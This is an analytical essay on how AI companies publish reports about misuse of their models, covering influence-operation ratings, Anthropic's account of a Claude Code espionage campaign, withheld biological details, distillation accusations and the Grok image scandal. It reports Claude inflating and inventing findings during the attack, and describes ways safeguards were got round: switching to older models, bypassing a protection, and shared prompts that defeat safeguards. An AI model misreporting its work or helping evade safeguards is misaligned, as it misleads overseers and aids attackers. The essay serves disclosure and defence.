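| 2 | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one | "Stop News", after OpenAI lowered its rating |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", a Russian content farm |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | "Trolling Stone", about a criminal case in Argentina |
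| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | |

Researchers can apply the scale as soon as they find an operation, because it uses only what they can observe and doesn't require them to know what the operators wanted or whether anyone changed their mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues for a stricter test that compares people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation. That would measure influence better, but investigators can rarely make the comparison for a campaign they have just discovered. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns change public opinion.

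### Rating "Fish Food"

An article about "Fish Food" could easily be alarming. The Russian network behind it has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. One of the network's ChatGPT users wrote a post that drew more than 150,000 views on X. The same user also worked on plans for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year.

Using the scale leads to a calmer account of the operation, which OpenAI's investigators placed at the top of Category 3. It falls in that category because the posts appeared on X and Telegram, in several languages and on accounts with separate followings. To reach Category 4, it would have needed help from mainstream news outlets, and OpenAI saw none. The $600,000 doesn't count towards the rating because the investigators found no activity in Africa that matched the plans.

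The post with 150,000 views came from an X account with over 600,000 followers. It was one of seven posts that ChatGPT wrote in response to a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The least viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

OpenAI did not rate the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but it published figures that indicate the campaign's limited reach. None of the YouTube videos it found had more than four views. The user behind the status reports claimed that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. In the next sentence, OpenAI added that fewer than 150 of those posts, under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments, so a reporter quoting the 50,000 would see the low engagement right after it.

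### When a rating misleads

OpenAI placed "Trolling Stone" at the low end of Category 4, above "Fish Food", because regional news sites in Argentina seem to have published some of its articles, even though its typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions. The scale is based on where content spread, and a small news site counts for more than a very popular X account. Someone who saw only the two ratings would probably guess wrong about which operation had more readers.

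An Iranian operation in the October 2026 report also reached Category 4. Its operators placed almost 100 articles under seven fake names in about a dozen small and medium outlets. According to Bot Mutiny, one of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff don't review community posts before they appear. Posting there is much easier than persuading an editor to publish an article. Johnson's article nevertheless introduced the ratings as a measure of "severity".

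"Dark Clark" was the first operation that OpenAI placed in Category 5. Its operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. The Peruvian and Polish press ran matching stories, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Bolivia's government denied a claim, made in a fake audio clip, that it was about to cut off water to La Paz. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

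That warning was necessary, but the operators could still find the Category 5 rating useful. They were using ChatGPT to write reports for a superior, and OpenAI had given them its highest rating yet and called their work "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" that it had disrupted. The firm behind Doppelganger presented fact-checks to its client as proof of success, and a Category 5 rating would work just as well. OpenAI could have explained which officials and news outlets reacted without announcing that no earlier operation had scored so high. Few contractors would want to put a name like "Trolling Stone" in a sales pitch, so OpenAI's joke names for operations may help a little.

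A low rating can also make a dangerous operation look harmless. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes Chinese-speaking users who posed as journalists and consultants. OpenAI put the public part of their work at the low end of Category 2. It discounted one account's 17,000 followers because the account had posted for three days in 2014 and then not again for almost ten years, which suggested that someone had taken it over. But the users also translated offers to pay for classified documents, and one official who accepted could do more damage than thousands of ignored posts. OpenAI had too little evidence to assess that side of the operation.

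*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need a large audience but not those that can succeed without one. It quotes Anthropic's call in April 2025 for new ways to assess operations built on relationships and community membership. The scale is also a poor fit for harassment. For example, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement described operatives who posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident, which didn't require anyone else to see it.

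### Naming the International Burke Institute

On 25 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. The institute ranks countries by "sovereignty". Šlerka (2026) reports in *International Burke Institute* that Russia comes fourth in the ranking, after the United States, China and Switzerland.

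OpenAI had a good reason to name the institute, since academics can't ask a website to stop using their names if they don't know which website it is. Exposure also damages a front organisation more than a nudify service, because an editor who learns that a think tank is a front will probably stop quoting it, while someone who wants a fake nude doesn't care whether the seller is respectable.

OpenAI also named two Telegram channels connected to the operation and several scholars whose work or picture the institute had misused. It did not name the operators or say which Russian company or agency they worked for.

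Outsiders could check much of the evidence. OpenAI's investigators reviewed 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The page for one supposed migration expert showed a photograph of an Australian food scientist. An article about Germany called its former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, which suggests a machine translation of a Slavic speaker's text, but not necessarily a link to Russia. The evidence for Russia was in the ChatGPT accounts, where people wrote prompts in Russian and asked the model to remove any sign of the language from the English text.

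The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation* reports that the institute rejected this description and says it operates in Israel, publishes original research and keeps an open library of important works by other scholars. A library might explain why the site hosted other people's articles, but not why it credited some of them to the wrong authors. In its headline, the newspaper called the institute "Tel Aviv-based", although its location was the part of its story most in doubt. The newspaper was more careful in the social media version, where it called the institute an "alleged fake Israeli think tank".

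OpenAI wrote that the posts got few views and that the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. It rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3. The summary at the top of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* also states that the posts "earned little reach". TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*, does not mention the reach.

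Outlets had more trouble describing the role of AI accurately. According to the Council's summary, the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, and TechRadar's full headline says it spread misinformation "on ChatGPT". OpenAI had written that neither the articles nor the country reports came from its models, and that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting them. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* made this distinction clearly. AI companies focus their reports on their own products, so readers may think that AI did most of an operation's work.

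Naming the institute led to further discoveries. The Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its current or former experts on the site, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, put the researchers' denials in the headline. The vice rector of a Czech university learned he was on the list when Šlerka's newsroom contacted him.

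Šlerka also reports that reputable news outlets and academic texts had used the institute's index and several of its studies. If so, the operation may belong in Category 4, which would mean OpenAI rated it too low. OpenAI had mostly examined social media posts. Šlerka quotes the Council's Jessica Brandt, who called the operation's reach modest. But a citation in a respectable publication can mislead readers for years, and editors can now search their archives for the institute's name and correct articles that cite it.

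Exposure doesn't seem to have closed the institute, since Šlerka was still describing its website in the present tense six weeks later. His article gives the site's address, and OpenAI's report links to the institute's country reports when it quotes them, so some readers of each probably visited the site. Links to archived copies would let readers check the quotations without sending the site any visitors.

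### OpenAI's stake in the argument about data centres

In June 2026, OpenAI reported on two groups of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China, and OpenAI was itself one of the targets. It thought the people in one group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. They wrote comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity costs, and fake accounts posted these on X alongside links to genuine news stories. The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

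OpenAI would benefit if people came to associate opposition to data centres with Beijing, and the wording of its June report makes this possible conflict of interest harder to dismiss. In its February and August reports, OpenAI described its work as building tools that help people solve hard problems. In June it said it was building "democratic AI" governed by "common-sense rules", and it called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. These statements take positions in the debate that the operators had tried to join. OpenAI disclosed that the operators had targeted it, but did not disclose its own interest in the building of data centres.

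Critics with no connection to China are the most likely to suffer. If a woman tells a council meeting that a proposed data centre will raise her electricity bill, the developer can now reply that Chinese propagandists make the same argument. That doesn't weaken her argument, but some councillors may trust her less. OpenAI could have made this reply harder to use. It called the story about stolen data "entirely false" but did not say whether the claim about electricity costs was true, even though the operators had taken some of their material from what OpenAI called a legitimate regional newspaper.

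OpenAI anticipated part of this objection. It called the debate legitimate, said the operators were exploiting existing concerns, and did not claim that the operation had changed public opinion. At least some of the coverage repeated these caveats. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI was not blaming Chinese influence for people's dislike of data centres. New Kerala (2026), which carried a news agency's story, quoted the company's finding of no "meaningful breakout". But the caveats are about whether the operation worked, and they don't explain why a company with so much at stake should be the one to publicise it.

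An operation this small would normally be a candidate for private notification. It had not spread beyond its own accounts, so it failed Phillips's tipping-point test, and X had apparently already suspended some of the accounts independently. OpenAI argued that the case mattered for what it revealed about the operators' intentions, and compared it with earlier Chinese campaigns against companies that mine and process rare earths. Other AI companies might well want such a warning. However, the earlier campaigns were exposed by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant, not by the mining companies. OpenAI could have given its evidence to a similar group and let it decide whether the public needed to know.

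The report also makes the operation hard to assess. OpenAI didn't say how many ChatGPT accounts it had banned or how many X accounts it had found. It rated the activity Category 1 because it was confined to one platform, but it had written earlier that one group's content had appeared on several platforms, which would suggest at least Category 2 by Nimmo's definitions. The difference matters little for such a small operation, but readers need the number of accounts and posts to judge for themselves.

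### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have already corrected one of OpenAI's ratings. In October 2024 the company placed "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because the operation appeared to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and independent researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. A year after its first report, OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 and explained why. The researchers could check the partnerships because the websites were public. Šlerka's work on the Burke Institute also relied on public material, and it suggests that OpenAI's rating in that case was too low.

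Public evidence can disappear, though. OpenAI used behaviour to link the accounts that complained of stolen data to the rest of the Chinese operation. These accounts did not appear to have posted text from ChatGPT, but they reposted the operation's material, and accounts from both groups quoted the same post within hours of each other. Once X had suspended accounts, outsiders had to rely mainly on OpenAI's screenshots. A published list of technical indicators, such as the one Meta released for an earlier Chinese campaign, would at least let other researchers look for the same accounts in their own archives.

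The most important evidence is often in chat records that only OpenAI can see. Before October 2026, fact-checkers had exposed one false story in the "Dark Clark" case, a video claiming that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators' reports to their superior connected such stories to Russia. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that nobody had previously attributed some of these campaigns to Russia. This attribution was the most valuable part of OpenAI's report, but readers have to take the company's word for it.

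Readers also have to trust what OpenAI writes about its own product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) put the most flattering part of the February report in its headline. OpenAI had also disclosed that the same user got ChatGPT to edit status reports on such operations. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, but no outsider could have discovered it otherwise.

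Other companies' records provide a partial check, since an operator who uses ChatGPT usually has accounts elsewhere. According to Šlerka, Meta agrees with OpenAI that the Burke Institute is part of a Russian operation. OpenAI wrote in the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that a report from Anthropic had helped it link an operation described there to one it had disrupted itself. Such agreement is better than one company's word, but it isn't fully independent, because the companies exchange tips and may start from the same suspicion.

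OpenAI could let a few outside researchers read the relevant chats in confidence, with details about uninvolved people removed. The researchers could confirm that the prompts were in Russian or that ChatGPT refused a request, and publish their conclusion without the prompts. In a case like the one in June, they could also advise on whether to publish. OpenAI would still choose which operations to show them, so they would have no way of finding the ones it leaves out.

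## How much method Anthropic publishes in its misuse reports

OpenAI's reports on influence operations rarely describe methods that would be dangerous if copied. Anthropic also reports on people who used Claude to break into computer networks or plan risky biological research, so it takes a greater risk if it explains too much. Security teams need detail to recognise the same attack elsewhere, and outsiders need it to check Anthropic's claims. But imitators can also learn from it, as Trend Micro showed in an experiment with one of its own published analyses.

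Some details are riskier to publish than others. The address of an attacker's server is little use to an imitator, but an account of how the attacker combined ordinary tools is more useful. The risk of publishing wording that got a chatbot to comply is harder to judge. The company can fix its own model before publishing, but the same wording may still work on a competitor's.

### What Anthropic left out in November 2025

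In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

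The report contains a diagram of the hackers' system, an account of the campaign in six phases, and tables showing how long Claude and the human operators spent on particular tasks. It contains no indicators of compromise. Anthropic did not name the victims, described the hackers' tools only by type, and did not explain why it blamed China.

Security researchers objected within days. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." He added that the techniques were all standard and that security products could already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who listed what such a report usually contains, including domains, file fingerprints, details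 of fraudulent emails and the names of tools. Without these, djnn argued, a security team had no way to find the attackers in its own network. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that did include indicators, which the security company Volexity had published a month earlier and which also covered suspected Chinese hackers who used AI.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate openly available models out of existence. Meta had released its own models openly, so he had a stake in the argument too. But Anthropic had published little that outsiders could check, which made the accusation harder to answer.

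Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had chosen not to release them more widely. CyberScoop quotes no reason for this. One possible reason is that a published list shows attackers which of their servers investigators have found, although these hackers already knew they had been caught because Anthropic had banned their accounts. A small company or hospital without such an agreement could not check whether the same group had visited its network.

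Klein gave CyberScoop some of the evidence linking the group to China. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese hackers, and its targets matched what Chinese intelligence would want. It mostly worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The overlap with earlier hackers is the strongest evidence, since anyone can fake a work schedule, but it is also what outsiders most needed indicators to check. SC Media pointed out that no government agency had publicly confirmed the attribution.

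### Which details the critics wanted

The critics wanted different things. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote on LinkedIn that defenders needed more specifics, such as prompts, code samples and failures. Prompts and code would also be the most useful details for an imitator. Beaumont's complaint about indicators was easier to address, since an imitator would learn almost nothing from a list of addresses.

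Anthropic had therefore withheld some of the details that were safest to publish and had published an outline of the method. But the outline was fairly general. Klein said that building the software that directed Claude was the hardest part of the operation, and the report includes none of that software's code. The idea was not secret either, since researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier that year to automate much of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop.

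Anthropic also published some of what Easterly wanted. It disclosed that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Defenders can learn from this that the attack was less automatic than a headline might suggest, and the disclosure is of little use to an imitator beyond giving a reason for caution.

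In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it had investigated was by then using this method. It pointed to free software that does much of the same job, but did not discuss whether its own publication had helped the method spread. Anthropic could check by searching the records of banned accounts for passages from its reports, since some of the people learning from them would probably paste passages into Claude or ask about them.

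Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers may have wanted the publicity. She thought a Chinese state group that cared about secrecy would have used a private model instead of an American company's, and that the attack might have been a message to Washington. If she is right, the report delivered that message even though it left out indicators. But the hackers may have thought Claude was the best tool available and expected to go unnoticed for longer.

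In August 2025, three months before the espionage report, Anthropic tried a different compromise. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. Anthropic printed simulated versions of the criminal's files, including a ransom note, with general descriptions in brackets replacing the specifics. Readers can see how such a demand works without a victim being exposed, but a simulated document is not evidence, because nobody can match its wording to a real attack. The simulated instructions also kept the headings and the order of the steps, which may help a beginner.

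### Hacking, influence and biology in September 2026

The September 2026 report covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, conventional weapons, biological research and the copying of AI models. The amount of detail varies greatly by subject.

| | Hacking | Influence operations | Biological research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code names for groups | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who is identified | Some hackers, by online handle | Companies, state bodies and media outlets | Nobody |
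| Victims or targets | Mostly described by type | Some politicians named | Not applicable |
| Indicators | Network addresses, domains, names of malicious software | Fake news sites and social media accounts | None |
| Method | Step-by-step diagrams of attackers' systems | How operators organised and disguised their work | Aims of the research, in outline |

The hacking cases contain much of what the critics asked for in November, although there is no evidence that Anthropic was responding to them. Each group has a code made up of the letters GTG and a number, which is much less useful to a criminal than a memorable name like WormGPT. Malpedia, a reference library run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, now uses the codes to index Anthropic's reports, so a defender can look up one group without reading about all of them.

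Anthropic was less careful about the names criminals had chosen for their own services. One case gives the name and web address of a shop for stolen payment card details, and the name of the bot through which customers reached it. Anthropic defanged the address so that it can't be clicked, but a customer can still type it in. Anthropic could have shared it privately with banks and police. Another case names a search engine that a hacker built for looking up supporters of a political movement in stolen data, which tells anyone who wants to harass those supporters what to look for.

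The report also shows how harmless-looking details can identify someone. Anthropic did not name two students it linked to a Chinese espionage operation, but it gave the province, the type of course, the company where one of them had been an intern and a second company where that student was seeking a job. People at the university could probably work out who the intern was. No court has ruled on the accusation, and a security team could defend itself just as well without the student's employment history.

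Anthropic's choices about which methods to publish are easier to defend. Most of the attacks used familiar weaknesses, and Microsoft had already described one of the less familiar methods in July. Repeating a public description gives defenders a reason to review it and gives attackers little new information. The main exception is a flaw in widely used website software, which Anthropic called previously undocumented and summarised in a phrase. Anthropic did not say whether the software's developers had fixed the flaw.

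Anthropic names more organisations in its influence cases. It traced one operation to a French advertising agency and another to a technology company in Istanbul, and named both. In the French case, it printed a sample of the roughly 70 fake news sites and offered the full list separately, so investigators could get every address without the report publishing them all. Naming the companies may deter reputable clients, but it also shows people who want an influence operation where to buy one. Anthropic rated eight of the nine cases on the Breakout Scale. The highest rating was Category 4, which it gave to a Russian-run operation that broadcast through a radio station in the Central African Republic.

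Anthropic published no code names or indicators for the five biological cases. It said it was withholding the institutions, the countries and the "specific biological agents or research techniques involved". It explained that the people were working scientists, that it was not claiming they meant harm, and that "identifying them or their labs could expose them to harm". That doesn't explain why it withheld the techniques. Presumably it withheld them because a dangerous biological method could do far more damage than a method for stealing passwords, and because defenders cannot block a virus by adding it to a list.

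Anthropic withheld less than it promised. Two of the cases name the virus the researchers were studying, and another names a family of viruses. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the company withheld the agents' names, then names one of the viruses in the next paragraph. Anthropic may have meant that it withheld the names of particular strains, but it should have made that clear. Scientists in a small field might recognise a colleague's project from the virus and the research aim, even if the laboratory isn't named.

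Anthropic also revealed which of its older models one researcher used after filters on the newer ones blocked such work. This helps readers judge how well the safeguards performed, but other researchers also learn which models to try. Anthropic judged that the older models gave mostly clerical help, so the risk was probably small.

Klein told the New York Times that the cases were "incredibly nuanced", according to The Next Web. The same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic did not know whether anyone planned to weaponize the research. That uncertainty is another reason to publish less, because a scientist wrongly linked to biological weapons may never recover professionally.

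Anthropic gave its clearest rule for publishing indicators when it reported on a scam by a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. AI personas on the apps talked to at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic wrote that its published indicators were "limited to infrastructure we assess to be operator-controlled and useful to the community". It sent details about the app stores directly to Apple and Google. It also published the apps' names, which makes sense because users can recognise an app that deceived them, and few people will download an app they know is a scam.

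That rule appears only in that one case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the general outline of the team's work on its website, promises to share findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", but doesn't explain how the team decides.

### What 832 banned accounts show together

A company can also publish counts of cases instead of describing each one. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques kept by the American nonprofit MITRE, which produced 13,873 observations.

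They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Many security formulas multiply such factors instead, which would give a score of zero to someone who built working malware but had no known victim. Adding the factors avoids this, but a high score then reflects how worrying the activity was, not how likely an attack was to succeed.

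Defenders can learn from the totals what no single case could show. About two thirds of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. A security team with limited time might therefore prioritize signs of AI-assisted movement inside its network. An imitator learns much less, because the techniques were already in a public catalogue and the totals don't show how anyone combined them. Anyone Anthropic banned by mistake also stays anonymous.

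The totals leave out the order of events. The Chinese espionage group from the November report received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more, so a reader who had only the totals would have missed the most dangerous group in the study. The group stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out one stage after another with little supervision. ATT&CK has no category for that, so Guru and colleagues had to return to the individual case to explain it.

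Their explanation also included details that Anthropic had left out in November, such as the number of techniques, the names of some of them and part of the group's technical set-up. Waiting almost seven months made the information less useful to anyone trying to stop the attack, but it still helped outsiders understand the claim. The later publication suggests that a company can publish a cautious first account and add to it afterward.

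In the study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have skewed the sample toward more active or more serious users. The rise could be real, but outsiders can't rescore the accounts to check. Defenders also can't use aggregate figures to decide what to block. Anthropic continued to send its partners indicators from individual cases, so the aggregate figures supplemented case-by-case disclosure.

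### When unusual cases become the news

Anthropic warned near the top of the September report that its cases were not typical. Some coverage included the warning, such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), which quoted it in the third paragraph. Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), written for Axios, ran under a headline about five ways that people had exploited Claude "for war, spying and repression". The illustration showed the Earth with a skull-shaped continent, and the summary line was about an Iranian operation that used Claude to help target American naval forces. According to Anthropic, that operation had collected publicly accessible information and drawn up targeting recommendations, but Anthropic did not report an attack.

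Even a specialist outlet can exaggerate a case. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers in the November report had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic had written that they targeted roughly 30 and succeeded in a handful of cases.

Anthropic, like journalists, may generalise too far. In its September report, it inferred broad trends from cases it had picked because they were notable and new. One such trend was that AI's role in hacking had become "increasingly autonomous". If a company bans 1,000 accounts and describes the ten most autonomous attacks, all ten will look highly autonomous whether such attacks make up 1% of the total or half of it. The study of 832 accounts is a better guide, and it found that most users were still preparing for attacks. But it ended in March, so habits may have changed by the summer.

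For the biological section, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in countries it considers hostile and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had dangerous uses. The count doesn't measure how often people misuse Claude for biology, but it helps keep readers from assuming that every such scientist is working on a weapon. The hacking section has no similar count. Even the number of accounts Anthropic banned over the same months would have given readers some sense of scale.

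### Accusations against competitors

The last part of the September report is about distillation, training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, through thousands of fake accounts. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as their own.

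Anthropic has a great deal to gain if people believe the accusation. The accused companies sell competing models, and customers or governments may avoid a product they regard as a stolen copy. Anthropic argued that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards, but did not discuss its own commercial interest. The safety argument is plausible, but the research Anthropic cited for the danger was its own.

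The evidence is mainly Anthropic's own counts of exchanges and accounts. Unlike most of the hacking cases, this part has no list of indicators that another company could compare with its records. Anthropic gave the developers GTG codes, so they now appear in Malpedia's index alongside spies and extortionists.

Some outside support comes from the FBI and two other American security agencies, which CyberScoop reported had that same week accused Chinese AI companies of systematic copying. According to The Next Web, Beijing rejected the accusations. The agencies' statement is weaker evidence because readers don't know how much of it rested on information from Anthropic and other American developers. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in April that they would work together to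 detect such copying and report on it publicly. The three companies are rivals, but they have the same interest in this dispute.

Anthropic also published more detail about methods here than in the biological cases. It outlined how some developers had bypassed a protection on Claude, and said it was still introducing new defences. Describing the weakness makes the accusation more credible, but Anthropic could have waited until the new defences were in place.

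The people whose questions reached Claude without their knowledge deserve more protection than their suppliers. Anthropic described what several of these people had been working on, including an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who had revealed internal code and working passwords. It did not name the engineer or the company, but the engineer had not chosen to use Claude, and Anthropic could have shown that private data was leaking without describing anyone's work.

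### What companies share in private

Private notification avoids some of these problems, since a company can give a competitor details that would be dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranged an agreement for sharing such information in March 2025. The agreement's six participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that they may exchange information about flaws in models, threats to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve detection or test a model.

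These limits help competitors talk to one another without breaking antitrust law or giving away trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. Another developer can use these prompts to test its own model for the same weakness, but publishing them would help thousands of people get around safeguards. The Forum also plans to develop material it considers too sensitive to publish, and to include non-member companies.

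Several of Anthropic's cases show why one company's ban is not enough. The dating apps used models from several developers, each for a different job, so Anthropic passed its findings to the other developers. Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operation after OpenAI told it about a banned user who had returned to OpenAI's service. The Forum's agreement doesn't obviously cover this kind of campaign, so the tip may have come through another channel.

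Private sharing and publication can also support each other. Anthropic said in its August 2025 report that it found many accounts belonging to fraudulent North Korean remote workers through other people's public reporting, then found more with help from private partners. If the first investigators had shared their findings only with their own partners, Anthropic might not have known to look for these accounts.

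The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members' exchanges have led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no figures. It also argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or legal claims, which is probably true, and recommends that sharing should not trigger a duty to report to regulators. That recommendation also suits the Forum's members, since it could let them discuss a serious weakness among themselves without telling a regulator.

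Another channel may reach more defenders. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans in August for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. An exchange like this would help a hospital's security team most if it accepted members that don't develop AI, because the team could then receive the addresses that Anthropic gave only to its partners in November 2025.

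## Grok, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and retaliation against researchers

Reporters who found a nudify service could usually leave out its name, but they couldn't do that with Grok when people used it to undress women in photographs on X in late 2025 and early 2026. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it has a public account on X, the social network that Musk also controls. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the altered picture would appear under her post for anyone to see.

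Leaving out Grok's name would have protected nobody, because anyone on X could already find the tool. It would also have reduced the pressure on Musk's companies, which were the only ones able to switch it off. Authors still had to decide whether to show the pictures, quote the requests or explain how people got around new limits.

Bouchaud (2026) faced some of these choices early, in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics. On 2 January Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and nearly all of those came from someone other than the original poster. Some of the targets were teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as to be shown as a ballerina. Other users then asked for sexual or degrading versions.

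Bouchaud withheld the resulting images but printed several of the requests word for word. An imitator would learn little from them, since they took no skill to write. But paraphrasing them would have been safer, because most of the content was still on X and a reader might have found a girl's post by searching for the exact words.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) described the images in words. They also reported that X's new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. That told some readers where they could still make them, but it also showed that X had dealt with only part of the problem. Publishing this detail seems worth the risk when the tool is already famous.

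### How outsiders counted the images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches and campaigns against online hate and false information. CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual.

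The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results. In the sample, 12,995 images, or 65%, met the definition. CCDH also identified 101 sexualised images that seemed to show children. It scaled these counts up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in those 11 days, so each image in the sample represented about 231 on X. CCDH estimated that Grok had posted just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

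If the sample was random, chance could move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for classification errors, and both software and people have trouble telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

The definition of a sexualized image affects the estimate more than chance does. It includes swimwear, so a picture like the one Musk shared of himself in a bikini would count. According to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not looked at the original photographs or the requests, or determined whether anyone had consented. The three million therefore includes some images of people who wanted them, and perhaps some of people who were already wearing swimwear in the original, so it does not measure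 how many women were undressed against their will.

Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate. They got the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content. The reporters checked a selection by hand.

| | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
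|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million |

The three counts used different definitions and dates, so the gaps between them don't show that any is wrong. All three support the claim that a large share of what Grok posted was sexual or close to it.

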